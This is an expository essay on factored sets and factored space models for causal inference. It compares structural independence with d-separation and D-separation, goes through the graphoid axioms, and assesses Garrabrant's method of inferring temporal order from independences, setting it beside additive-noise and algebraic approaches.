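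This construction differs slightly from Christiano's. A structural causal model can give the pavement a single noise variable with four values: always wet, never wet, wet only if it rains, and wet only if it doesn't. Specifying their probabilities takes three numbers, and the probability of rain is a fourth, so the model has four free parameters. The 2024 construction has three, because it makes whether the pavement would be wet with rain independent of whether it would be wet without rain. The graph does not imply this independence, and no data on rain and wet pavements could test it, since we never see the pavement both with and without rain on the same occasion.

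The extra assumption affects counterfactuals but not the probabilities of observations. In the earlier treatment example, two structural models with the same trial results implied opposite answers about whether a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. The factored space built from the graph gives a probability of one half that the patient would have. Rohin Shah explains that we can imagine the same world with one factor changed because the factors are independent. That works within a given factored set, but a factored set translated from a graph may give counterfactual answers that the graph doesn't support.

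### What the translation preserves

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the translation preserves three things, the first of which is the set of distributions. The product distributions on Ω give the nodes exactly the joint distributions that factorise along the graph. This is because a given combination of node values occurs when, for every node, the factor that matches its parents' values holds that node's value. These factors are different for each node, so their probabilities multiply to give the graph's product formula.

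The second result is that two nodes are structurally independent given a set of other nodes if and only if that set d-separates them in the graph. This follows from the first result, the fundamental theorem and the 1988 theorem on d-separation. In each theorem, the criterion holds exactly when independence holds in every distribution in a certain set, and the translation matches the two sets.

The third is the ancestor relation. If every node has at least two possible values, a node's history consists of all its own factors and all those of its ancestors, so one node comes strictly before another exactly when the first is an ancestor of the second. This holds for the radio too, because the translation does not fix the functions. It gives the complaint a factor for every combination of station and volume, so in some worlds the neighbours object to a particular station, and the dial is therefore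 in the complaint's history.

The number of worlds can become enormous. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 factors, so its factors alone have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. But the number of free parameters is no larger than before, since the node's probability table also has 1,024 rows.

All three results are about the graph's own nodes. A factored space also assigns histories to variables computed from several nodes, which yields some independences that no graph captures.

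### Reversing the arrow

Suppose we draw the arrow from the wet pavement to the rain instead. The three factors are now whether the pavement is wet, whether it rains if the pavement is wet, and whether it rains if the pavement is dry. To give every combination of rain and wetness the same probability as before, their probabilities must be 0.48, 0.36/0.48 = 0.75 and 0.04/0.52 ≈ 0.077. But wetness now has a history of one factor and rain has a history of three, so wetness comes strictly before rain.

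The same is true for any other probabilities, because both graphs allow every joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables. By the fundamental theorem, the two factored spaces also have the same structural independences among variables computed from rain and wetness. They differ only in independences that involve the hidden factors. In the first space, whether the pavement would get wet if it rained is structurally independent of rain but not of wetness. In the second, whether it would rain if the pavement were wet is structurally independent of wetness but not of rain.

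This fits Garrabrant's definition of time, which is based on independence and takes into account every variable on the set of worlds, including unobserved ones. Translating a graph into a factored space therefore doesn't provide new evidence about the direction of the graph's arrows.

### Chains, forks and colliders

If the modeller knows the functions, Christiano's version with one noise variable per node is often easier to use. In the chain A → B → C, U_B and U_C are the noise variables of B and C. If each function depends on all its inputs and passes on the influence of everything upstream, the histories of A, B and C are {A}, {A, U_B} and {A, U_B, U_C}, so the variables come in that order. Given B, the history of C shrinks to {U_C}, which is disjoint from the history of A.

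In the fork B ← A → C, the histories of B and C are {A, U_B} and {A, U_C}. They share A, so B and C are not structurally independent. Neither variable comes before the other. Given A, the histories shrink to {U_B} and {U_C}, so B and C become structurally independent.

As an example of a collider, let A and B be independent bits and let the noise of C be a die roll. C is 1 if A and B differ and the die does not show a six, and 0 otherwise. There are 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 worlds. If the function for C were left open, the 2024 translation would use six factors and 64 worlds. The histories of A and B are {A} and {B}, and the history of C contains A, B and the die. A and B are therefore structurally independent, and both come strictly before C.

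The event C=1 contains a world with A=1, B=0 and a roll of 1, and another with A=0, B=1 and a roll of 2. Taking A from the first world and the rest from the second gives A=1, B=1 and a roll of 2, so C=0. The event is therefore not a rectangle with respect to {A}. It is a rectangle with respect to {A, B}, because C is 1 exactly when A and B differ and the die does not show a six. Given C=1, the histories of A and B are therefore both {A, B}.

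Given C=0, both histories also include the die, because C is 0 when A and B match or when the die shows a six. A and B are structurally dependent at both values of C, as the collider rule requires.

The probabilities show why the die belongs in one history and not the other. Suppose A is 1 with probability 0.3 and B is 1 with probability 0.2. Given C=1, the probability that A is 1 is 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63, however the die is loaded. Given C=0, this probability is about 0.10 if the die never shows a six, 0.15 if the die is fair, and 0.30 if the die always shows a six.

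## Where structural independence goes beyond d-separation

Geiger and Pearl, in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, proved that no rule can derive more independences from a causal graph than d-separation does. A criterion that goes further must therefore use more information than the graph contains. Structural independence can do so, because a factored space specifies the function that computes each variable. The translation from graphs leaves those functions open, so the two criteria agree on the graph's nodes and can differ only when the modeller knows something about the functions.

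### An average and its noisy copy

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the difference with a list of numbers X, their mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus independent noise. Suppose a statistics office asks two people a yes-or-no question. X is the pair of answers, which is 00, 01, 10 or 11 with equal probability. Y is their mean, which is 0, ½ or 1. To protect the two people's privacy, the office publishes only Z = Y + N, where the noise N is 0 or ½ with equal probability.

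Three things are true of these variables:

- X and Z are independent given Y. If the average is ½, the published figure is ½ or 1 with equal probability, whether the answers were 01 or 10.
- Y and Z are independent given X. Anyone who knows that the answers were 01 already knows that the average is ½.
- Z depends on X and Y. For example, the office publishes 1½ only if both people said yes.

No graph on X, Y and Z matches all three. No set of nodes can d-separate two linked nodes, because the link is itself an open path. So if a graph shows that X and Z are independent given Y, and that Y and Z are independent given X, then it can't link Z to either X or Y. But a graph with no links to Z implies that the published figure is independent of the answers. The natural graph, X → Y → Z, gets the dependence right but doesn't show that Y and Z are independent given X, so the distribution violates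 faithfulness.

This is a practical problem for causal discovery. Many algorithms begin with a link between every pair of variables and delete a link when they find a conditioning set that makes its two variables independent. Here they would delete the link from X to Z after conditioning on Y, and the link from Y to Z after conditioning on X, leaving Z unconnected no matter how much data they had. Some algorithms include special rules for deterministic variables to avoid such mistakes.

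The factored space has three factors: the two answers and the noise. Given X, the history of Y is empty and the history of Z contains only the noise, so Y and Z are structurally independent. Given Y, the history of X contains at most the two answers and the history of Z contains only the noise, so X and Z are structurally independent. Without conditioning, the history of Z contains all three factors and overlaps with the histories of X and Y, as expected.

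### The graphoid axioms

The average violates the intersection property, the rule used in the incentive proofs for the two thermometers. The property is one of several axioms that theorists use to compare notions of independence. In the table, A, B, C and D are sets of variables, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Axiom | Rule | Ordinary independence | D-separation in a plain graph (small d) | Structural independence |
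|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | A ⊥ B given C implies B ⊥ A given C | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | A ⊥ (B, D) given C implies A ⊥ B given C | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | A ⊥ (B, D) given C implies A ⊥ D given (B, C) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | A ⊥ B given C and A ⊥ D given (B, C) imply A ⊥ (B, D) given C | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersection | A ⊥ B given (D, C) and A ⊥ D given (B, C) imply A ⊥ (B, D) given C | no | yes | no |
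| Composition | A ⊥ B given C and A ⊥ D given C imply A ⊥ (B, D) given C | no | yes | yes |

In *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) call a relation a semi-graphoid if it obeys the first four axioms, and a graphoid if it also obeys intersection. They explain weak union and contraction as the idea that learning an irrelevant fact should not change what is relevant to what. Pearl and Azaria Paz had conjectured that the first four axioms generate every general law of probabilistic independence, but Milan Studený refuted this. Two different relations can therefore agree on every row of the table.

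An encrypted message shows why ordinary independence violates composition. Let M be a one-bit message that is 1 with probability 0.3, let K be a key chosen by a fair coin flip, and let the ciphertext C be M XOR K, which is 1 when M and K differ and 0 when they match. The message is independent of the key. It is also independent of the ciphertext, because C is 1 half the time whatever the message is. But the key and the ciphertext together determine the message.

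Structural independence satisfies composition here because the message and the ciphertext are not structurally independent. The history of C contains both M and K, so it overlaps with the history of M. Composition holds in general because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their histories, and a history disjoint from two others is also disjoint from their union.

The message and the ciphertext are independent only because the key is exactly fair, as in the earlier example of the two coin flips. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish whether one variable provides information about another from whether the same source of randomness influences both. A cryptographer needs to know whether the ciphertext provides information about the message, so structural independence is the wrong test for whether a cipher leaks.

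Intersection fails, for example, when the recipient sends a reply R that depends partly on the message M and partly on chance. The key and the ciphertext C together determine M, so R is independent of M given the key and C. Likewise, the key and M determine C, so R is independent of C given the key and M. Intersection would then imply that R is independent of M and C together given the key alone, which is false because R depends on M. Histories give the right result for all three independence claims.

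Pearl and colleagues note that intersection holds if every combination of values has positive probability. A deterministic function always excludes some combinations. For example, C cannot be 1 when M and K match. If the encryption machine occasionally made a mistake, all combinations would be possible and intersection would hold. The reply and the message would then be dependent given the key and the ciphertext, but if mistakes were rare, detecting that dependence would take an enormous amount of data. An algorithm that assumes intersection can therefore go wrong even when no relation is perfectly deterministic.

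### What Proposition 5.8 proves

A graph is a perfect map of a distribution if its d-separations are exactly the distribution's independences. A factored space is a perfect map of a distribution, with respect to some chosen variables, if the variables' structural independences are exactly their independences in the distribution. Proposition 5.8 of *Factored Space Models* shows that if some graph is a perfect map of a distribution, then some factored space is too. It also shows that a factored space can be a perfect map of a distribution when no graph on the same variables is.

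The first part follows from the translation of graphs into factored spaces. For the second, Garrabrant and colleagues use a space with a single factor that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The two variables are the value itself and whether it is above 0. Once we know the value, whether it is above 0 is fixed, and a fixed quantity is independent of everything, including itself. No graph can represent this, because a node is never d-separated from itself given a different node.

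This counterexample works only if a variable can be tested for independence from itself. Pearl and colleagues rule that out by defining independence and d-separation only for sets of variables that don't overlap. Under their convention, a graph with one arrow between the two variables matches the distribution perfectly, because it only has to show that they are dependent. The statistics office example is a better counterexample, because the proof that no graph fits it doesn't involve testing a variable against itself.

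The proposition also doesn't imply that every distribution has a matching factored space. The encrypted message with a fair key has none, because its independences violate composition, which structural independence always satisfies. If the message is also fair, the joint distribution is uniform on four worlds, a case Garrabrant had already said his framework could not treat sensibly.

Geiger and Pearl had already acknowledged in the 1980s that many distributions have no perfect map among graphs. They cited Thomas Verma's result that any representation that can capture all patterns of independence must grow in size faster than any polynomial in the number of variables. Geiger had found a way to represent any distribution with a collection of graphs, but it needed exponentially many on average. Geiger and Pearl therefore settled for graphs in which every d-separation is a true independence,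 and accepted that some independences would not appear.

### Deterministic nodes in a graph

Proposition 5.8 compares factored spaces with graphs whose nodes are all treated alike. Geiger and Pearl had already proposed a stronger rule, later called D-separation (with a capital D), for graphs in which some nodes are exact functions of their parents. Mooij proves that this rule is equivalent to applying ordinary d-separation after enlarging the conditioning set. One enlarges the set by adding every deterministic node whose parents are all in it, and repeating until there is nothing left to add.

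D-separation appears to cover the example of the average, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that it does not. In the graph X → Y → Z, with Y marked as deterministic, X determines Y, so conditioning on X adds Y to the conditioning set, and Y then blocks the path from Y to Z. Their claim would be right if a determined node could block a path only when it is not an endpoint. But under the 1989 definition, a path is open only if the conditioning set determines none of its nodes, and Mooij's account of the 1990 paper by Geiger, Verma and Pearl explicitly includes the endpoints.

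D-separation therefore correctly identifies all three relations among the answers, the average and the published figure. It violates intersection, as this example requires, and obeys composition, because it is ordinary d-separation with a larger conditioning set. In the table of axioms, it would have the same entries as structural independence.

Mayer, who co-wrote *Factored Space Models*, explains that D-separation leaves the functions of deterministic nodes unspecified, whereas structural independence uses the actual functions. D-separation therefore finds only the independences that hold for every choice of those functions.

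In the encrypted message example, D-separation misses an independence because it can't take into account that XOR is reversible. The graph has arrows from M and K to C and from M to R, and C is deterministic. If we condition on the key and the ciphertext, D-separation doesn't add the message to the set, because the message isn't a function of its parents. The path from M to R therefore stays open, even though the message is certain. Leaving it open would be correct if C could be any function of M and K. For example, if C were 1 only when M and K were both 1, a key of 0 would produce a ciphertext of 0 for either message, so the key and ciphertext wouldn't always determine the message.

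We could redraw the graph so that the message is a function of the key and the ciphertext. D-separation would then imply that the message and the reply are independent given the key and the ciphertext. But the new graph would need an arrow from the key to the message, so it would no longer show that these two are independent.

D-separation can also miss an independence when a function uses different inputs in different circumstances. In the earlier example, a coin decides which of two machines makes Ann's part and which makes Bob's. Either machine could supply either person, so a graph needs arrows from both machines to both parts. Each machine is then a fork between the parts that stays open given the coin, so d-separation does not show that the parts are independent given the coin. Structural independence does, because it computes a separate history for each result of the coin.

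The next table shows which of these independences each criterion detects.

| Independence | d-separation | D-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and published figure, given the average | yes | yes | yes |
| Average and published figure, given the answers | no | yes | yes |
| Message and reply, given the key and ciphertext | no | no | yes |
| Ann's part and Bob's part, given the coin | no | no | yes |
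| Message and ciphertext, when the key is fair | no | no | no |

So structural independence is more than d-separation in other notation, although the example of the average does not prove this. Unlike the older graphical rules, it uses particular functions, and its definition applies to every variable that can be computed from the factors, even one that has no node in the graph.

Finding a history can be much harder than checking d-separation, which an algorithm can do in time proportional to the number of arrows. Let F be a long logical formula whose inputs are independent yes-or-no factors, and let Y be 1 if F is true and an extra coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The coin belongs to the history of Y exactly when some combination of inputs makes F true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a fast general method for finding histories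 would also solve a large class of other hard problems quickly.

The modeller also has to know the functions, but often knows only that a relation is deterministic. D-separation suits this situation, and so does recent work on estimating the effects of interventions. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that knowing that some variables are functions of their parents can make it possible to calculate an otherwise incalculable causal effect, even if the functions are unknown. This knowledge can also reduce the number of variables one has to observe.

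The website that shows political posts illustrates both benefits. To estimate how posts affect clicks, the site had to adjust for each user's interest in politics. Suppose the site records users' occupations but not their interest, and interest is an exact function of occupation. Conditioning on occupation then fixes interest and blocks the path through it, so the site can adjust for occupation instead, without knowing which occupations go with an interest in politics. If occupation influenced interest without fully determining it, some of the bias would remain.

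### Variables that constrain one another

Another approach changes which interventions are legitimate. In an ordinary structural causal model, one can intervene on any set of variables at once, which is why Kenton and colleagues do not put two coin tosses and their number of heads in the same graph.

Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock gave axioms for causal models with constraints, which let the modeller require, for example, that the number of heads match the tosses. Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Joris Mooij proposed a related framework, causal constraints models. Mooij ranks causal constraints models as the most general in a series that starts with causal graphs, followed by structural causal models and his own bipartite models. He presents the bipartite models as a compromise between generality and the ability to reason with a graph.

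Garrabrant and colleagues have two objections to both kinds of constraint model. The first is that the constraints apply to a fixed list of variables, and functions of those variables don't automatically count as variables too. This seems minor, since a modeller who needs another variable can add it together with its constraint. The more serious objection is that neither kind of model has a criterion for independence comparable to d-separation, so constraint models are not an alternative to factored spaces for determining which variables must be independent.

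They do address what it means to intervene on a derived variable, which histories leave open. Suppose both people answered yes and someone wants to lower the average to ½. If other variables depend on only one of the answers, it matters which answer they change. Physical quantities can have the same ambiguity. In Mooij's bathtub, the two ways of fixing the depth described earlier correspond to cutting down the side so that the tub overflows at the chosen height, and to sealing a full tub at that height.

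### Separate models for separate levels

Causal abstraction puts the average and the answers in separate models rather than in one graph. A detailed model describes the small-scale variables, a simpler one describes the large-scale variables, and a map translates states of the first into states of the second. The simpler model is a good abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simpler model.

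In the statistics office example, the detailed model has arrows from the two answers to the published figure, and the simpler model has a single arrow from the average. Setting the average to ½ means setting the answers to either 01 or 10. Both choices give a published figure of ½ or 1 with equal probability, so the average has a definite effect and the abstraction works. If the office instead weights the first answer by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, answers of 10 produce 0.7 plus noise and answers of 01 produce 0.3 plus noise, although the average is ½ in both cases. The simpler model is then wrong because the average no longer has a definite effect on the published figure.

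A factored space reveals the same error in a different way. With unequal weights, the answers and the published figure are structurally dependent given the average, because the average omits information that affects the figure. Since a factored space contains both levels, we can also ask about independences that mix them, such as whether the average matters once we know the answers. If the levels are in two separate models, neither model can express that question alone.

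Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that separate models might be used because a single graph can't represent deterministic relations faithfully. That may be part of the explanation, but separate models also let us leave out details. In their example of a gas, the temperature is a function of the energies of all the particles. A factored space that contained both the temperature and the energies would need to account for every particle, whereas an engineer with a good model of temperature can ignore them.

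Causal abstraction is also further along in the study of neural networks, to which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it in 2021. Their detailed model is the network's internal activations, and their simpler one is an algorithm the network might be carrying out. A researcher can change some of the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in using their ideas for the same purpose but do not develop this application.

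One obstacle to applying factored spaces to a trained network would be finding the factors. A typical network's activations are exact functions of its input, and factored spaces handle such relations well. But the factors have to be independent, and the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image are not. The space would therefore need hidden factors behind the input, and someone would have to identify them before computing any histories.

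## Inferring which of two variables comes first

Standard causal discovery can't determine the direction of an arrow between two variables from those variables alone. Garrabrant argues that factored sets sometimes can, even when each variable is a single bit.

Suppose a company finds two unlabeled logs of the same one-bit messages, one kept by the sender and the other by the receiver. Let X be a message's entry in the first log and Y its entry in the second. The first log is the sender's, but the company doesn't know this. Each message is 1 with probability 0.3, and the transmission line flips it with probability 0.2, whether it is 0 or 1. Let V be 1 if the line flips the message and 0 otherwise. Then Y = X XOR V.

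| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A discovery algorithm given only X and Y can test whether they are independent. They are not, since Y is 1 for 80 per cent of messages with X=1 and 20 per cent of those with X=0. The algorithm therefore links them but, as in the sprinkler example, it cannot choose a direction, because X → Y and Y → X both reproduce the table.

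Garrabrant also checks whether X is independent of X XOR Y, which is 1 when the logs disagree and is therefore the same variable as V. The logs disagree on 20 per cent of messages with X=0 and 20 per cent of those with X=1, so X and V are independent. But they disagree on 37 per cent of messages with Y=1 and only 10 per cent of those with Y=0, so Y and V are dependent. He infers from this that X comes before Y.

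A user of causal graphs could reach the same answer by adding V as a third node. X and V are independent and each is dependent on Y, so the algorithm would draw the collider X → Y ← V. The new information comes from testing a variable that nobody recorded. Graph discovery has no rule for choosing such variables, and it cannot include every variable that can be defined from two bits.

### The proof from histories

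The proof needs two facts, that X and V are structurally independent and that V is not constant.

1. Y and V together determine X, because X = Y XOR V. Every factor in H(X) is therefore in H(Y) or H(V).
2. H(X) and H(V) have no factor in common, so all of H(X) lies in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H(V) lies in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X).

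H(X) is therefore strictly inside H(Y), which means that X comes strictly before Y.

The proof does not depend on what the factors are, so it also applies to models with hidden structure. The simplest model has two factors, X and V, and four worlds. In another model, the line flips a message only when two independent faults, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, occur together. That model has eight worlds but still only four possible pairs of log entries. H(Y) contains three factors, and H(X) is still a strict subset of it. One can always add more hidden factors, so infinitely many models fit the logs. Garrabrant counts an order as inferred only if it holds in all of them.

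He collects the evidence in an "orthogonality database" made up of two lists. The first contains triples of variables (A, B, C) where A and B must be structurally independent given C, and the second contains triples where they must not be. The database for the logs needs one entry in each list. The first entry is that X is independent of V, and the second is that V is not independent of itself, which means that V is not constant.

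Adding an entry can only exclude models, so it never overturns an inference. But the entries can together exclude every model. Any order then holds trivially in all the models that fit, because there are none, so the inference is worthless.

### Three bits in order

Garrabrant's second example has three observed bits. Suppose a clerk copies the receiver's log into a third log, Z. For each message, the clerk copies Y with probability 0.6, writes 0 with probability 0.2 and writes 1 with probability 0.2. The clerk's behaviour is a third factor with three values, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 worlds. The database has six entries:

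- X and V are independent.
- X and Z are independent given Y, and so are V and Z.
- X and Z are dependent without conditioning, and so are V and Z.
- Y does not completely determine Z.

These facts imply that X comes strictly before Y and Y strictly before Z. The earlier argument again shows that X comes strictly before Y. Since X and V also determine Y, H(Y) consists of exactly the factors in H(X) and H(V).

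The second half uses conditional histories. The event Y=0 means that X and V are equal, so it is not a rectangle with respect to H(X), just like the event that two coins match. Garrabrant shows that it is also not a rectangle with respect to any set that contains a factor from one of the two histories and lacks a factor from the other. Given Y, a conditional history must therefore contain all of H(Y) or none of it.

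X can still be 0 or 1 once we know Y, so its conditional history is not empty and must be all of H(Y). Z is independent of X given Y, so the conditional history of Z contains none of H(Y), which means the factors in H(Y) make no difference to Z once Y is known. They do make a difference when Y is not known, because X and Z are dependent, so they must affect Z by changing Y. Every factor in H(Y) can change Y and therefore Z, so H(Z) contains all of H(Y). H(Z) also contains some other factor, here the clerk's behaviour, because Y does not completely determine Z.

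Without V, graph discovery would again find no direction, because the two chains and the fork all fit the independence of X and Z given Y. With V as a fourth node, it would find the collider at Y and then orient Y → Z, because the opposite arrow would create a new collider.

### When the independence is a coincidence

The database requires *structural* independence, but from the logs we can learn only that X and V are independent in one distribution. To infer structural independence from this, Garrabrant has to assume that the distribution is generic, which plays the same role as assuming faithfulness for graphs.

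The inference depends entirely on the genericity assumption, because other models also fit the table perfectly. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, any distribution has a trivial model with a single factor. Here that factor would have four values, with probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. X, Y and V would all have the same history, so none would come before another. The factored space translated from the graph Y → X also fits, and in it Y comes strictly before X. In both models, X and V are independent only because the probabilities happen to have the right values, and the assumption rules both models out for that reason alone.

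The coincidence is that the logs disagree equally often when X=0 and when X=1. A line that flips bits regardless of their value would explain this well, but in other cases the equality can arise for reasons unrelated to which variable came first.

Suppose X is whether a person is taller than the median and Y is whether the person is older than the median, in a population that includes children. Say that 30 per cent of people are above both medians, 30 per cent are above neither, 20 per cent are above only the height median and 20 per cent are above only the age median. X and Y then differ for 40 per cent of people, and for the same share of the tall, the short, the old and the young. So X and Y are each independent of X XOR Y. By Garrabrant's argument, height would come strictly before age and age strictly before height, which is impossible.

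No model fits if both independences hold in the database. A researcher who tested only one of them would miss the problem and infer an order. Such coincidences have probability zero when the probabilities come from a smooth distribution, but that result does not apply here because the researcher created the even splits by cutting at the median. Moving the cut-offs would usually destroy both independences, so it is sensible to check several, though this would often leave the researcher with no inference.

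The uniform distribution on four worlds, which Garrabrant concedes he cannot handle, is an extreme version of this problem. Under this distribution, X, Y and V are pairwise independent, and any two determine the third. If all three independences were structural, H(X) would have to lie within the union of H(Y) and H(V) but share no factor with either. H(X) would then be empty, which is impossible because X is not constant.

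A more common difficulty is that there is no independence to find. Suppose X is whether a patient has a disease and Y is the result of a test. The test misses 12 of 60 ill patients and gives a positive result for 7 of 140 healthy ones. It is therefore wrong for 20 per cent of the ill and 5 per cent of the healthy, so X is not independent of X XOR Y, which is whether the test is wrong. Garrabrant's argument does not apply, even though the disease comes before the result. Most joint distributions of two bits are like this, since the independence requires the two error rates to be exactly equal.

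With samples of this size, the method could even give the wrong order. The test is wrong for 7 of the 55 patients with positive results (13 per cent) and 12 of the 145 with negative results (8 per cent). That gap could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap between 20 and 5 per cent for patients with and without the disease. A researcher who treated variables as independent whenever the data failed to reject independence would therefore conclude that the test result comes before the disease. A larger sample would reveal the mistake, but the data would then support neither order.

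Even when the equality is exact, the direction can be hard to detect if the messages are split almost evenly between 0 and 1. If the messages in the logs were 1 with probability 0.49 instead of 0.3, the logs would differ on 20.6 per cent of messages with Y=1 and 19.4 per cent of those with Y=0. Detecting this difference reliably would take more than 15,000 messages.

A reader asked Garrabrant which real situations have the kind of distribution his argument needs. He pointed to the example of colour and grueness, and to the danger of starting with the wrong variables, but did not list any real situations. A study of smoking, tar and cancer, for instance, might instead have recorded the total amount of harmful material in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. This danger is a good reason to study factored sets, but it does not show how often the two-variable argument will work on real data.

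In his 2021 paper, Garrabrant responds more directly to the problem of missing independences by suggesting that one might infer order without any. A model with n binary factors has n free probabilities. If there are more than n + 1 possible observations, the distributions the model can produce lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all distributions. Data on that surface would be evidence for the model even if no two observable variables were independent. With three observed bits, for example, the space has seven dimensions, and the surface for a model with five binary factors has at most five. Garrabrant presents this as speculation and gives no method for finding the surfaces. For two observed bits, however, physicists had already found many of them.

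### Older methods for two variables

In *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, Lee and Spekkens (2015) study two observed bits that are functions of independent hidden variables. They derive the exact conditions that each choice of functions imposes on the bits' joint distribution. To do this, they write the probabilities of the observed bits as polynomials in the probabilities of the hidden variables, then eliminate the hidden probabilities from the equations.

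The elimination is easy for the logs. Let a be the probability that X=0 and b the probability that V=0, and write p₀₁ for the probability that X=0 and Y=1. Then

p₀₀ = ab,  p₀₁ = a(1 − b),  p₁₀ = (1 − a)(1 − b),  p₁₁ = (1 − a)b.

The products p₀₀p₁₀ and p₀₁p₁₁ both equal ab(1 − a)(1 − b), so the distribution must satisfy

p₀₀p₁₀ = p₀₁p₁₁.

With the numbers in the table, both sides of the equation equal 0.0336. If Y were the original and X the noisy copy, the equation would be p₀₀p₀₁ = p₁₀p₁₁, but here the two sides are 0.0784 and 0.0144. When all four probabilities are positive, both equations can hold only if p₀₀ = p₁₁ and p₀₁ = p₁₀, which makes each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. So X and Y both pass the test only in cases like the height and age example.

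The first equation is equivalent to the independence of X and V. Lee and Spekkens therefore had the same test, but they derived it from an assumption about how the noise works. Other functions give conditions that are not independences, and some of these are inequalities. These conditions don't always reveal a direction. For example, suppose an alarm sounds only if there is a fire and its battery works. The only constraint this puts on the distribution is that the alarm never sounds without a fire. A model in which the alarm comes first, and there is a fire whenever the alarm sounds or some other cause is present, produces the same distributions.

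Lee and Spekkens catalogue the classes of models with up to four hidden bits. They tried many models with five and found no new class, but they have not proved that the catalogue is complete. They doubt that the algebra will scale to larger problems, and they assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution. They prove that for any model with an arrow between the two bits, some model with only hidden common causes produces the same distributions, so their equations can identify the functions but not an arrow. For instance, both logs might be copies of an original message, the first perfect and the second with errors.

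Additive noise models, an older approach, assume a similar form, Y = f(X) + N, where N is noise independent of X. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that for continuous variables and a linear f, one can work out the direction from the distribution as long as the noise is not normally distributed. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extended the idea to whole numbers and to cyclic scales such as wind direction or the seasons. On a cyclic scale with two values, addition is XOR, so the logs are a special case.

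Their method fits a model in each direction and tests whether the residual is independent of the supposed cause. If it is independent in only one direction, they infer that direction. If it is independent in both or neither, the method gives no answer. They show that on a cyclic scale the residual is independent in both directions when, for example, the noise is uniform, or when X is uniform and f is a simple shift. For bits, these are the cases where V or X is a fair coin flip. They conjecture that the method can always find a direction when X, Y and the noise are all non-uniform and f is not constant, and they prove a somewhat weaker result.

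With ordinary addition, the possible values alone can reveal the direction. Suppose a football team scores 0 or 1 goals in the first half (X) and, independently, 0 or 1 in the second, and let Y be the total. If Y=0, X must be 0, but if Y=1, X could be 0 or 1. If we modelled X as a function of Y plus noise, the noise would have one possible value when Y=0 and two when Y=1, so it could not be independent of Y.

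A method for ordering any number of binary variables already existed when Garrabrant and colleagues described a closely related one, based on independence between functions of the observed variables, as limited to two binary variables. In *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models*, Inazumi, Washio and colleagues (2012) assume that each variable is some function of earlier ones, XORed with its own independent noise, which must not be a fair coin flip. They show that a variable is last in the order exactly when its probability of being 1, given all the others, is always either q or 1 − q for some fixed q. In the logs, Y meets this condition because it is 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, depending on X. X does not, because its probabilities given Y are 0.10 and 0.63, which don't sum to 1. The algorithm finds the last variable, removes it and repeats.

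All these methods depend on the assumed form of noise being realistic. The 2016 paper *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* argues that additive noise is a natural assumption when the variation comes from measuring an otherwise exact relation, but less so for discrete variables. The medical test example supports this, since such tests rarely have the same error rate for ill and healthy people. Garrabrant does not explicitly assume XOR noise, but his argument for inferring an order from two bits needs the equality that XOR noise produces, and it fails in the same exceptional cases.

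The two approaches can differ when variables have more than two values. Suppose a lift's energy use is Y = |X| + N, where X is the number of floors it travels, positive for up and negative for down. Using an additive noise method, we would infer that X causes Y. In a factored set, Y and N together determine |X| but not the direction of travel. The proof from histories therefore shows only that the distance |X| comes before the energy use, which seems right because direction doesn't affect energy use.

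### Mayer's version for structural causal models

Mayer adapts the two-bit example to real-valued variables in an unknown structural causal model. If V₁ is structurally independent of V₁ + V₂, then V₁ is an ancestor of V₂. If the model has no other variables, V₁ is a parent of V₂.

For example, let V₁ be a person's earnings and V₂ a benefit that tops the earnings up to a guaranteed income. This income varies from person to person, is always higher than the earnings and does not depend on them. The total V₁ + V₂ is therefore independent of V₁. Since V₁ is the total minus V₂, H(V₁) lies in H(V₂) by the argument from histories. Mayer's proof also requires each variable to have its own noise. The noise of V₁ is then in the history of V₂, and can only have got there through V₁.

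The same proof works for any operation that forms a group, which means roughly that one can always undo it. XOR and multiplication of positive numbers are two examples.

The assumption that the independence is structural matters as much here as it did for bits. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Then V₂ − 0.5V₁ is independent of V₁, and V₁ − 0.5V₂ is independent of V₂. A researcher who tested every weighted sum would find evidence for both orders, as with height and age. The same happens for any correlated pair of jointly normal variables, so the normal distribution causes the same problem for continuous variables as the even split does for bits.

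Mayer calls the example a toy and lists causal discovery among the topics for further work. The example shows that structural independence can in principle reveal a direction in a structural causal model, but it is not a procedure for analysing data.

### Whether a computer could do it in general

The proofs for two and three bits each begin with a well-chosen database. A general method would have to decide, for any database, which orders follow from it. Garrabrant wrote in 2021 that he did not know whether this problem is decidable, meaning whether some algorithm always gives a correct answer in finitely many steps.

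If an order does not follow from the database, a computer can establish this by checking larger and larger finite models until it finds one that fits the database and violates the order. If the order does follow, this search never ends. A limit on the size of the models to check would solve the problem, but Garrabrant had no such limit. A computer could also search for proofs like the ones above, but nobody has shown that every valid inference has such a proof.

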